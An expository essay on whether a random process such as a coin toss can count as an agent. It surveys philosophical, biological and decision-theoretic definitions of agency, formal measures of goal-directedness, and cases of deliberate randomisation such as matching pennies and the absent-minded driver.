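# Whether a random process can be an agent, and how to define agency from particles to institutions

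## The main definitions of an agent and why they disagree

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. People are the standard example, but some people also count animals, companies, computer programs and single cells. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use the word to distinguish what something does from what merely happens to it. A rock that rolls down a hill moves, but few people would say that it does anything.

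To start neutrally, an agent is a system to which people attribute actions and goals. People disagree about what justifies the attribution. A random process is a system whose outputs people describe with probabilities. A tossed coin is one example, and because it aims at nothing, it looks like the clearest case of a non-agent. If it isn't an agent, unpredictability alone can't be the reason, because a good poker player bluffs unpredictably on purpose and some bacteria find food by turning in random directions. Whether a random process can be an agent depends on the definition of agency, and four are in wide use.

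### Four definitions

Most philosophers of action start from people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, Markus Schlosser describes what he calls the standard theory, in which an agent is something that can act intentionally, and an act is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. Much of this comes from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers from 1963 onward. For Davidson, the relevant mental states are a favourable attitude toward some kind of act and a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it, and he unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions, intentional under "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler". The man is the agent because the action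 is intentional under at least one description. Similarly, someone who empties a cup of coffee on purpose, thinking it is tea, is the agent of the spill, but someone who spills it because a neighbour jiggles their hand is not.

The words "in the right way" are the theory's weak point. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His own mental state caused exactly the movement he had in mind, but loosening his grip was not his act. The theory also limits agency to creatures with the necessary attitudes, and Davidson held that only creatures with language have them. Most philosophers who are more generous to animals still require real inner states that represent the world, not just behaviour that looks as if such states caused it.

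Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, started from prediction instead. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or ignore its mechanism and assume it will work as designed (the design stance). Neither is practical for people and many other systems, so one takes the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as rational, works out what beliefs it ought to have in its situation and then what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

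The obvious worry is that the method works on anything. Dennett himself points out that one could attribute to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a strong desire to stay there. These attributions add no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit. Assuming that a chess player wants to win, however, makes her moves much easier to predict. Perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, and an observer can discard the rest without knowing anything about her brain.

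A good enough physicist would never need the intentional stance, which raises the question of whether agency depends on the observer. Dennett replies that such a physicist could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares and still miss something real, the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a related test, under which attributing a goal is justified when it unifies behaviour that a mechanical explanation leaves unconnected. For example, "it wants food" explains the many ways an animal seeks food in response to different sensory inputs, which no single chemical explanation covers.

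Proponents of a definition from theoretical biology hope that it needs neither a mind nor an observer. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, splits one of them into having goals and adapting to meet them, for a total of four. The illustrations below are from the 2009 paper.

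1. The system has a boundary that sets it apart from its surroundings. A gas in a container has none of its own, since the container holds it together.
2. The system is the source of its own actions. A kitten whose mother warms it gets something it needs, but the mother does the warming.
3. The system has goals or norms, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body and answer to no goal.
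4. The system adapts what it does in order to meet those goals, as a cell does when it adjusts how much its membrane lets through.

It proved difficult to define what makes an agent the source of an action. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird supplies very little and is surely acting. They also considered statistical influence, but a diver and a person who falls off the same cliff move in much the same way once they are in the air. They settled on a weaker requirement, that an agent can change the conditions under which it and its environment interact, as the diver does when jumping.

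They also insisted that the boundary and the norms come from the system itself. Their model is a living cell, a network of processes in which each one depends on another, supports another, and would run down alone. Whatever keeps the network going is good for it, and no outsider has to decide that. They did not restrict agency to living things, since habits or patterns of brain activity might form such a network too. But they did rule out systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed. (Abel and colleagues doubt that observers drop out so easily, and argue that the verdict on each condition depends on choices the observer makes.)

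Economists and many AI researchers have no such scruple about where goals come from. Their agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities; a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation; and a scalar utility function, which assigns a single number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An ideal agent of this kind picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

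EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o is an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the probability of rain is 0.3, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent carries the umbrella. If the probability falls to 0.1, leaving it has an expected utility of 9, so the agent leaves it at home.

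This definition is the most exact, but without some restriction it counts everything as an agent. If every outcome has the same utility, every act maximises utility. Abel and colleagues point to the matching result in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour, where a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. This is a mathematical version of the lectern example. Theorems that derive a utility function from orderly preferences do not solve the problem, because they apply only to things that already have preferences.

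The four definitions treat a chess program differently. Dennett includes it among the systems on which his method works, since a player does well to assume that the program wants to keep its rook. If it scores positions and picks the move with the best score, it fits the decision-theoretic description almost by construction. It fails the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, because programmers fixed what counts as winning and the program's continued existence does not depend on the result. On the standard theory, whether the program is an agent depends on whether its inner states are genuine beliefs and desires, which philosophers have no agreed way to establish. All parties could accept the same complete account of how the program works and still disagree about which part of that account bears on agency.

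### Whether, how much, and what kind

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people confuse separate questions. Whether something is an agent is a yes-or-no question, and Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as one by excluding any system that fails one of their conditions. How much agency it has is a separate question, and *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball 2023), a survey of the biological debate, suggests that agency may come in degrees and extend in some measure to the simplest forms of life. Both can be right, since things that qualify as agents can still differ in how much agency they have. But saying that agency comes in degrees doesn't settle where it begins. Ball reports that Alvaro Moreno, a philosopher of biology, argues that self-propelled particles lack true agency, however lively they look, because the individual particles have no goals.

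Agents also differ in kind, and distinguishing the kinds can resolve some disagreements. An article on human action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates at least four levels: unconscious or involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. As Schlosser notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if the standard theory describes only intentional agency, then simpler organisms can have a more basic kind without having beliefs, and Davidson and the biologists need not contradict each other.

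If each definition picks out its own kind of agency, the question "is it an agent?" may have four correct answers, and anyone who bases an argument on the word has to say which kind the argument requires. For example, showing that a system has a boundary doesn't support an argument that requires the system to have stable goals.

### Probability, policy, entropy

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. Each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6. A die that lands on six half the time is still a random process, since probabilities describe its outputs. The stricter term "purely random" means that all outputs are equally likely whatever the input.

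A policy can also be random. In general, it gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a commuter might always carry an umbrella in rain, carry it on three cloudy days in ten, and never carry it in sunshine. A fair coin can be described in the same form, with a 0.5 probability of heads in all three kinds of weather. In this notation, the commuter and the coin are the same type of object, so any difference between them must lie in how the probabilities change with the situation or in what produces them.

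Entropy measures how unpredictable an output is. For outcomes with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p ln p

which gives an answer in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A fair coin has 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a two-headed coin has none. The commuter's choice has 0.61 nats on a cloudy day and zero in rain or sunshine. The measure carries no information about purpose: a lectern and a person of iron habits both come out near zero.

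The word "random" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* entry distinguishes chance, which is a property of the process that produces an outcome, from disorder, which is a property of the sequence of outcomes. A tossed coin may land heads by chance, but a coin placed heads up involves no chance, though the two look identical afterwards. The sequence 1010101010 has equal numbers of ones and zeros, but it is not disordered because it follows a simple pattern. A fair coin will still produce exactly that sequence once in every 1,024 sets of ten tosses on average, as often as any other particular sequence. A process without chance can also produce a disordered sample. A researcher who surveys the incomes of everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7 is following a fixed rule, but can expect a sample as free of pattern as a lottery would give.

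So an observer who has only a record of what a system did cannot tell directly from it what kind of process produced the behavior. People are also poor judges of this. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people see patterns in random data and miss patterns that are there. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel described how readily viewers attribute the movements of animated objects to desires and intentions.

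### The hard cases

- A coin toss: its output takes no account of the situation, yet it has a policy on paper, and some utility function always fits it.
- A player who randomises on purpose: move by move, her choices may look exactly like the coin's, and she has a reason for them.
- A particle: some laws of physics have the same mathematical form as the pursuit of a goal.
- A thermostat: it responds to the room and corrects errors, but somebody else chose the target, and an engineer can explain it without mentioning one.
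- A bacterium: it maintains itself and gets to food by way of random turns, with no nervous system.
- An ant colony, a court and a market: each consists of members that may be agents already, so it is unclear what the whole adds and where its boundary runs.
- An AI system built on a language model: it draws its words from a probability distribution and produces fluent talk of goals, and one can draw its boundary around the model alone or around the tools and instructions as well.
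- An ideal utility maximiser: it satisfies the decision-theoretic definition perfectly, and nobody has ever met one.
- A committee of subagents, meaning parts of one agent that have goals of their own: the parts may pull in different directions while the whole still acts.

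## A coin toss, judged by its behaviour alone

Dennett's intentional stance doesn't clearly settle whether a fair coin is an agent. Someone could say that the coin is indifferent between heads and tails, and no run of tosses would contradict them, but this description wouldn't help them predict the next toss. Several researchers have since put Dennett's idea into mathematical form to calculate how much assuming a goal helps to predict what a system does. Their methods use only the system's behaviour, not its internal workings.

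### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent has a goal, and the observer predicts its output by working out what would best serve that goal. The two terms distinguish kinds of description rather than kinds of machinery. For example, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play well without looking ahead, yet "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of the numbers inside it would.

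The experimenters tried the idea on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a small walled grid with four coloured balloons. They chose its moves and then calculated which description explained them better.

Their devices react to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which together form a context. Nobody knows which device the triangle is, so the calculation averages over all of them, forming what statisticians call a mixture. The result is a simple learning rule in which the predicted probability of a move in a given context is (n + 1)/(N + 4), where N is the number of times the triangle has been in that context and n is the number of times it made that move there. If the triangle has been in some context three times and gone right each time, the predicted probability that it goes right again is 4/7.

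Each agent has one balloon as its goal, and an error rate. With an error rate of 0.1, it makes a best available move towards the balloon nine times in ten. The calculation averages over all error rates from 0 to 1 and over the four balloons. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the magenta balloon. Averaged over error rates, an agent with that goal would make those ten moves with probability 1/11. Magenta is one of four goals, so the probability averaged over all the agents is at least 1/44. Picking moves at random would produce the same path less than once in a million tries.

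Orseau and colleagues gave the two mixtures equal odds at the start. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

They reported each probability as a negative log likelihood, which is minus its natural logarithm. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 nat means the probability differs by a factor of about 2.7.

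| What the triangle did | Devices (nats) | Agents (nats) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The odds are nearly 300 million to one in favour of a device for the circling, and about 940 to one in favour of an agent for the direct route. An agent also explains the roundabout route better, even though that route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a triangle that only reacted to walls and empty cells would be unlikely to get there.

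Each of the 100 random steps in this experiment is like a coin toss with four possible outcomes. The mixtures differ by 144.11 − 141.64 = 2.47 nats, and e^2.47 is about 11.8, so the moves are 11.8 times as probable under the devices as under the agents. This gives the devices a probability of 11.8/12.8 = 0.92 and the agents 0.08.

Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the candidate explanations, however bad they are, so a fairly confident verdict doesn't show that either one fits well. An observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63 nats, which is better than both the device and agent explanations. If guessing had been a third candidate with the same prior probability, it would have ended up with about 95 per cent, the devices with less than 5 per cent and the agents with less than 0.5 per cent. Orseau and colleagues themselves say that random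 behaviour is difficult to explain as the work of either a device or an agent.

Some of the agents guess too, so treating guessing as an input-output rule doesn't favour the devices. When only one of the four moves is best, an agent with an error rate of 0.75 chooses uniformly at random, and when two moves are equally good, an error rate of 0.5 has the same effect. The error rate that best fitted the random steps was around 0.6, so the goal of the best available "agent" made almost no difference to what it did. The triangle also happened to go right all four times it faced a wall after moving up. This coincidence alone improved the devices' score by about 2 nats relative to guessing, so a lead of 2.47 nats doesn't mean much.

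Changing the candidate explanations can also reverse the verdict. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for a different one. Agents with a single fixed goal explained this worse than devices did (92.14 nats against 64.49). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agents' score fell to 30.30, which strongly favoured an agent. They accept such reversals because they call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

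The same formulas give a cleaner answer for an actual coin. Let the devices be coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. Let the agents be things that want heads or want tails, with every error rate equally likely. For a record of k heads in n tosses, both mixtures then give exactly the same probability:

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Eight heads in ten tosses, for example, have a probability of 1/495 whether or not the coin is assumed to be an agent. The probability that the coin is an agent therefore stays at its initial value of 0.5, however many tosses are observed and however they land. "It lands heads 80 per cent of the time" and "it wants heads and fails 20 per cent of the time" make the same prediction. On the grid, a single goal can explain many moves because it calls for different moves in different places. The coin is in the same situation at every toss, so it has no responses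 to different situations that a goal could explain together.

### How much better than chance

The obvious fix is to compare each explanation with guessing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It defines behaviour as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that one can predict the behaviour well by assuming that the system optimises that function.

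Hardly anything optimises perfectly, so they need a model of imperfect pursuit. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the behaviour beyond how successful it is. For a single decision, all these policies have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where d is an action, s is the situation, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action in that situation, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β represents how reliably the system picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. MEG uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best, and subtracts the score for guessing among the n actions:

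MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. It sees cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and moves one way or the other. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it misses.

- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty and scores ln 1 = 0. Guessing scores ln(1/2) = −0.69, so MEG is 0.69 nats, the most that one choice between two actions allows.
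- If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which gives the right move a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.
- If the mouse ignores the cheese and moves at random, no β does better than guessing, and MEG is 0.

All three mice turn left half the time and right half the time, and a record of their turns alone would look like fair coin tosses. Their scores differ because their turns match the position of the cheese to different degrees.

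In a larger test, MacDermott and colleagues took a good policy for crossing a small grid beside a cliff and mixed in more and more random moves. MEG fell towards zero for the grid's actual reward and for the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find. They also enlarged the target area so that more policies would do well by chance. MEG for the actual reward fell here too, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

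Any behaviour fits a constant utility function, but its MEG score for that function is always 0. The most random policy that fits a constant utility function is the uniform one, so the resulting prediction is only a guess. A fair coin matches the uniform policy exactly, but it still scores 0 for this and every other utility function, because nobody can predict its tosses better than by guessing.

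A loaded coin is more troublesome. Suppose it lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and someone proposes that it is trying to land heads, with a utility of 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The arithmetic is the same as for the second mouse: β is ln 2, and MEG is 0.19 nats. A two-headed coin scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. The scores also add up over successive decisions, so a hundred tosses of the loaded coin come to 19 nats. And the coin scores just as highly for trying to land tails, because MEG gives full marks for reliably avoiding an outcome as well as for reliably achieving it. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign.)

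They acknowledge that, given a wide enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would therefore tell us little, they say. An observer has to name target variables, the things the system might be trying to affect, and they recommend targets that exclude the system's own actions.

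That is not quite enough for the loaded coin. Suppose the coin decides which of two football teams kicks off, and the Reds always have heads. The kick-off is a consequence of the toss, not the toss itself, but the coin still scores 0.19 towards the Reds kicking off. Now suppose the teams draw lots before every match to decide who has heads. The coin lands heads as often as before, but the Reds kick off in only half the matches, and the coin's score towards either team kicking off drops to zero. The 80 per cent mouse keeps its 0.19 however often somebody moves the cheese, because its moves change with the cheese's position. The coin's 0.19 would return if an observer counted the draw as a target along with the kick-off, because the two together show which side came up. So the result depends on the choice of variables and on how much the situation varies, which is why some tests of agency deliberately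 change the surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question what a score of zero means. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is zero whenever the system has no influence over the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour in the empty maze is equally directed at cheese. They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Whether this mouse counts as able to affect its fate depends on how someone chooses to model it. They conclude that the measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity.

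They are right that a zero doesn't prove a goal is absent, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does. They treat MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and say it can be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure. On that reading, zero is the correct answer for the empty maze, because the mouse's wandering there is no evidence either way about its interest in cheese.

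Randomness can also come from a lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of an agent that had to find its way across grids. On larger grids with more obstacles, its moves were less often optimal and less consistent, although the task was the same. Judged only by how well the goal predicted its moves, the agent would seem less goal-directed on the harder grids. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that tries to separate a lack of skill from the lack of a goal. It estimates what a system is able to do, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. A coin cannot choose a side, so its best possible behaviour is whatever it already does, and the comparison gives no sign of a goal.

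### What only a deterministic system can do

The grid test limits the goals an observer may propose to four balloons, and MEG limits them to chosen target variables. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop such restrictions in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume the observer knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer then imagines an environment for the system, which doesn't have to resemble the real one. This environment takes in the system's actions, sends back inputs, and sometimes produces an event that counts as success. If no other policy would be more likely to achieve success at least once, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success.

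On these terms, everything has beliefs and goals. We can always imagine an environment where every policy has zero chance of success, which makes every policy optimal. We can therefore consistently treat a fair coin, a rock or a person as an ideally rational agent in a hopeless situation. This is the same problem as the constant reward, and nothing here rules it out.

The natural next step is to ask for more, and require a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. Someone who knew the goal could then work out exactly what the system would do. A coin can never meet this requirement. For a single toss, a fair coin is an equal mixture of a policy that always gives heads and a policy that always gives tails, and its chance of success is the average of theirs:

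S(coin) = ½ S(heads) + ½ S(tails)

Suppose success has a probability of 0.9 after heads and 0.4 after tails. The coin succeeds with a probability of 0.65, the average of the two, so a policy of always giving heads does better. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the coin is optimal, but so are always giving heads and always giving tails. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so a mixture of policies can tie for best but cannot be the only best policy. The coin is optimal only if heads and tails serve the supposed goal equally well, and in that case the goal gives no reason to expect a coin rather than something that always gives heads. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that the argument extends to longer and more complicated behaviour by showing how to split any policy that involves chance into a mixture of two different policies.

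They also prove the converse, that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some goal. The proof uses an environment designed for the policy in question. At each step, a system succeeds with probability 3/4 if it has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes, but after a single departure it can never succeed. A system that follows the policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while one that follows any other policy has some chance of departing before it succeeds. In the environment designed for a two-headed coin, for example, a fair coin gets a second try only if the first one fails and it has landed heads. Its chance of success S therefore satisfies S = 3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2 × S), which gives S = 6/7, or about 0.86, against 1 for the two-headed coin.

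The requirement excludes the fair coin, but it also wrongly excludes the poker player who bluffs at random. It wrongly admits the two-headed coin and Dennett's lectern, which we can describe as believing that it will lose all hope if it ever moves. If a policy is the only optimal one for some goal, that indicates that it is deterministic, which has no particular connection to agency.

If all deterministic behaviour is optimal for some goal, and all behaviour is at least tied for optimal, then agents show no distinctive pattern of behaviour that an observer could test for. McGregor and colleagues describe this result as, in a sense, a no-go theorem. In the companion paper, they say that it casts doubt on whether anyone could distinguish agents from non-agents in the way that *Agents and Devices* attempts.

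The grid results still hold despite the theorem. When the possible goals are the four balloons, the triangle that went straight to the magenta one is easier to predict as an agent. But the observer chose those goals. If the list had included "make exactly these moves in this order", the circling triangle would also have had a goal, and would have pursued it perfectly. Every test of this kind needs some limit on which goals count, and nobody can infer that limit from the behaviour.

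There are several ways to restrict the goals an observer can attribute to a system. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions from the targets, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Orseau and colleagues worked through a version of the penalty in which longer descriptions start with lower odds. But one can turn any agent into a device by adding a general-purpose planning program to its description, so the advantage of calling something an agent can never exceed the penalty for adding that program. They also considered penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. Because their method doesn't penalise the time agents spend planning, this may favour agent descriptions too strongly and make everything look like an agent. They suggested penalising goals more heavily to compensate, but the observer must again choose the size of that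 penalty.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score policies for goal-directedness without picking goals by hand. They ask how much more likely a policy is to turn up if one draws a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it than if one draws a policy at random. A constant reward is no longer a problem, because a random draw will almost never produce one. When they compared policies in thousands of small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one state, which the more goal-directed policies did less often. A lectern would score low by this standard, as it should. The observer still has to choose which reward functions are likely, and Xu and Rivera propose a variant that favours rewards confined to a few states.

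*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a formula that splits an observer's remaining uncertainty about a goal into two parts. The first part arises because different policies can produce the same record. Ten heads in a row could come from a two-headed coin, or from a fair one about once in a thousand attempts, and more tosses will soon tell them apart. The second part arises because different goals can produce the same policy. An animal that always walks to its food bowl might be after the food or the warmth of the lamp above it, and an observer can't tell which by watching while the lamp stays where it is. McGregor and colleagues assume the policy is known, and their theorem shows how much uncertainty about the goal is left.

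Extra information can reduce this ambiguity. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that applies when the observer already knows what an agent wants. Suppose a doctor wants to cure patients and chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition decides which of them works. If the observer makes the condition more common, the doctor will eventually switch treatments, and the point at which this happens reveals how effective the doctor thinks each treatment is. By repeating this process, the observer can work out the agent's picture of the relevant causes and effects. But this works only because the goal is known. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world, so behaviour alone cannot reveal both.

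McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows which goals and beliefs an observer can attribute to a system without contradiction, but cannot rank them by usefulness, as Dennett would. It treats "it must do exactly this or fail" as no worse an explanation than "it wants food", although they doubt that anyone will ever learn much from the first. They also acknowledge that it does not represent how a system thinks about its goals. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework cannot tell these beliefs apart. A later theorem has a similar limit. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can read beliefs about the environment into any system that succeeds at a regulation task, but they add that the beliefs come from the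 observer and may be trivial.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that the missing ranking has to do with limits on memory and computation, which they have only begun to study. Such limits already change one of their results, since among systems without memory, the only optimal policy for a goal can be a random one.

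## A player who randomises on purpose

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the two sides are the same, and loses a point to her if they differ. Suppose she shows heads 60 per cent of the time. If he notices, he can show heads in every round and win 60 per cent of them. He can exploit any other bias, or any pattern he spots, in a similar way. Her only protection is to show each side half the time, unpredictably, so that he wins half the rounds whatever he does. He must do the same to protect himself from her. When both play this way, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game.

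Her moves are now statistically identical to the tosses of a fair coin, so nobody could tell from the record whether a person or a coin produced it. Both have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and her MEG score towards winning is zero, because heads and tails win equally often against an opponent who also plays at random. But she shows each side half the time because any other rate would let the matcher beat her, while the coin's rate doesn't depend on an opponent.

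It is less clear whether her reason is a good one. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) discusses a penalty kick, which has the same structure. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other. Bayesian decision theorists assume that a rational kicker assigns a probability to each dive. If he thinks the goalkeeper is even slightly more likely to go left, shooting right is better than any random mixture. If he thinks the two dives are equally likely, randomising is only as good as always shooting right. The averaging argument that showed a coin can't be the only best policy for a goal also applies here, so randomising can tie for best but can't beat every fixed choice.

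Icard accepts the argument but points out that a kicker has no time to work out a sensible probability, and may be facing someone better at guessing. Randomising guarantees him an even chance of sending the goalkeeper the wrong way. If he has no more time to think and the best option he has found involves randomising, he should take it. People also seem able to randomise. When psychologists ask people to write down a random sequence, the results leave out long runs of the same item. But Icard describes a 1992 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which people who competed for money produced sequences that passed fairly strict tests of randomness.

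### The absent-minded driver

The kicker would not need to randomise if he could think for longer. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man for whom more thought can't replace randomising. He is in a bar, planning his drive home late at night. Home is at the second exit on the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Any fixed plan must therefore treat them alike. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so no fixed plan gets him home.

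Now suppose that he continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh random draw each time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected utility is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

V peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3, where the slope of the curve, 4 − 6p, is zero. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25, better than either fixed plan.

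Tossing a coin once, in the bar, would not help, because it would only choose between a plan worth 1 and a plan worth 0, so the averaging argument still applies. The argument fails when the driver randomises on the road, because two separate draws can produce "continue, then exit", which neither fixed plan produces. With p = 2/3, this happens two times in nine. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following earlier work by John Isbell, that randomising can be strictly better only for someone who cannot tell apart two points on the same route. Other kinds of forgetting, such as forgetting an earlier choice or piece of news, are not enough. McGregor and colleagues also cite the driver as the exception to their theorem that only deterministic behaviour can be uniquely optimal.

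If home is worth 3 instead of 4, V becomes 3p − 2p². The best p rises to 3/4, and V falls to 9/8. If home is worth only 2, the best p is 1, so he should drive to the motel. His best p depends on the payoffs, whereas a fair coin lands heads half the time whatever the payoffs are. The same is true in matching pennies. If the other player loses two points instead of one for a match on heads, and everything else stays the same, she should show heads only 40 per cent of the time.

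So one can often tell whether randomness serves a goal by changing the payoffs and seeing whether the probabilities change. This is a better guide than whether the randomness improves the result. Suppose a steering fault turns a car off the highway at half the exits it reaches. In the original problem, the fault would give the driver an average payoff of 1.25, more than either fixed plan. But it would turn the car off just as often if home were worth 2, and the driver would then average 0.75 when he could have had 1 by driving on. The test requires that the agent know about the change, and it can miss an agent whose best probabilities stay the same, as they would if all the payoffs doubled.

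Piccione and Rubinstein invented the driver partly because he seems to have reason to abandon his plan as soon as he starts to carry it out. If he continues with probability 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. When he reaches an exit, he should therefore believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he recalculates the best p with this belief, he gets 1/3, although he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before. It would then be unclear which policy his goal supports.

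Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road are different but consistent. The recalculation treats him as choosing p for both exits at once, when he can only decide what to do at the one he has reached. Suppose he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 2 on average and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. He believes he is at the first with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

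### Limited memory and mere ties

Icard argues that every real agent has a milder form of this driver's problem, because it receives far more information than it can store. In one of his examples, a guesser watches a coin and has to say whether it lands heads 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, when both are equally likely at the start. The guesser has only two memory states, one for each answer. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99 per cent until the first tails and then guess 90 per cent forever. This is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57 per cent after 200, because even the 99 per cent coin eventually lands tails. A guesser who switches back to 99 per cent with a probability of about 0.03 after each heads is right about 77 per cent of the time, however long the tosses continue.

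Another example is a motorist who will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each time she fails to stop, she has a one in ten chance of a fine of 20. Each stop wears out the car more than the last, and K stops cost 1.1^K in total. If she can remember what she did at earlier signs, her best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of about 27.1. If she can't remember, and doesn't randomise, she can only stop every time, which costs 28.1, or never stop, which has an expected cost of 71. Driving through each sign with a probability of one in ten lowers the expected cost to about 27.4, close to that of the best plan with a memory.

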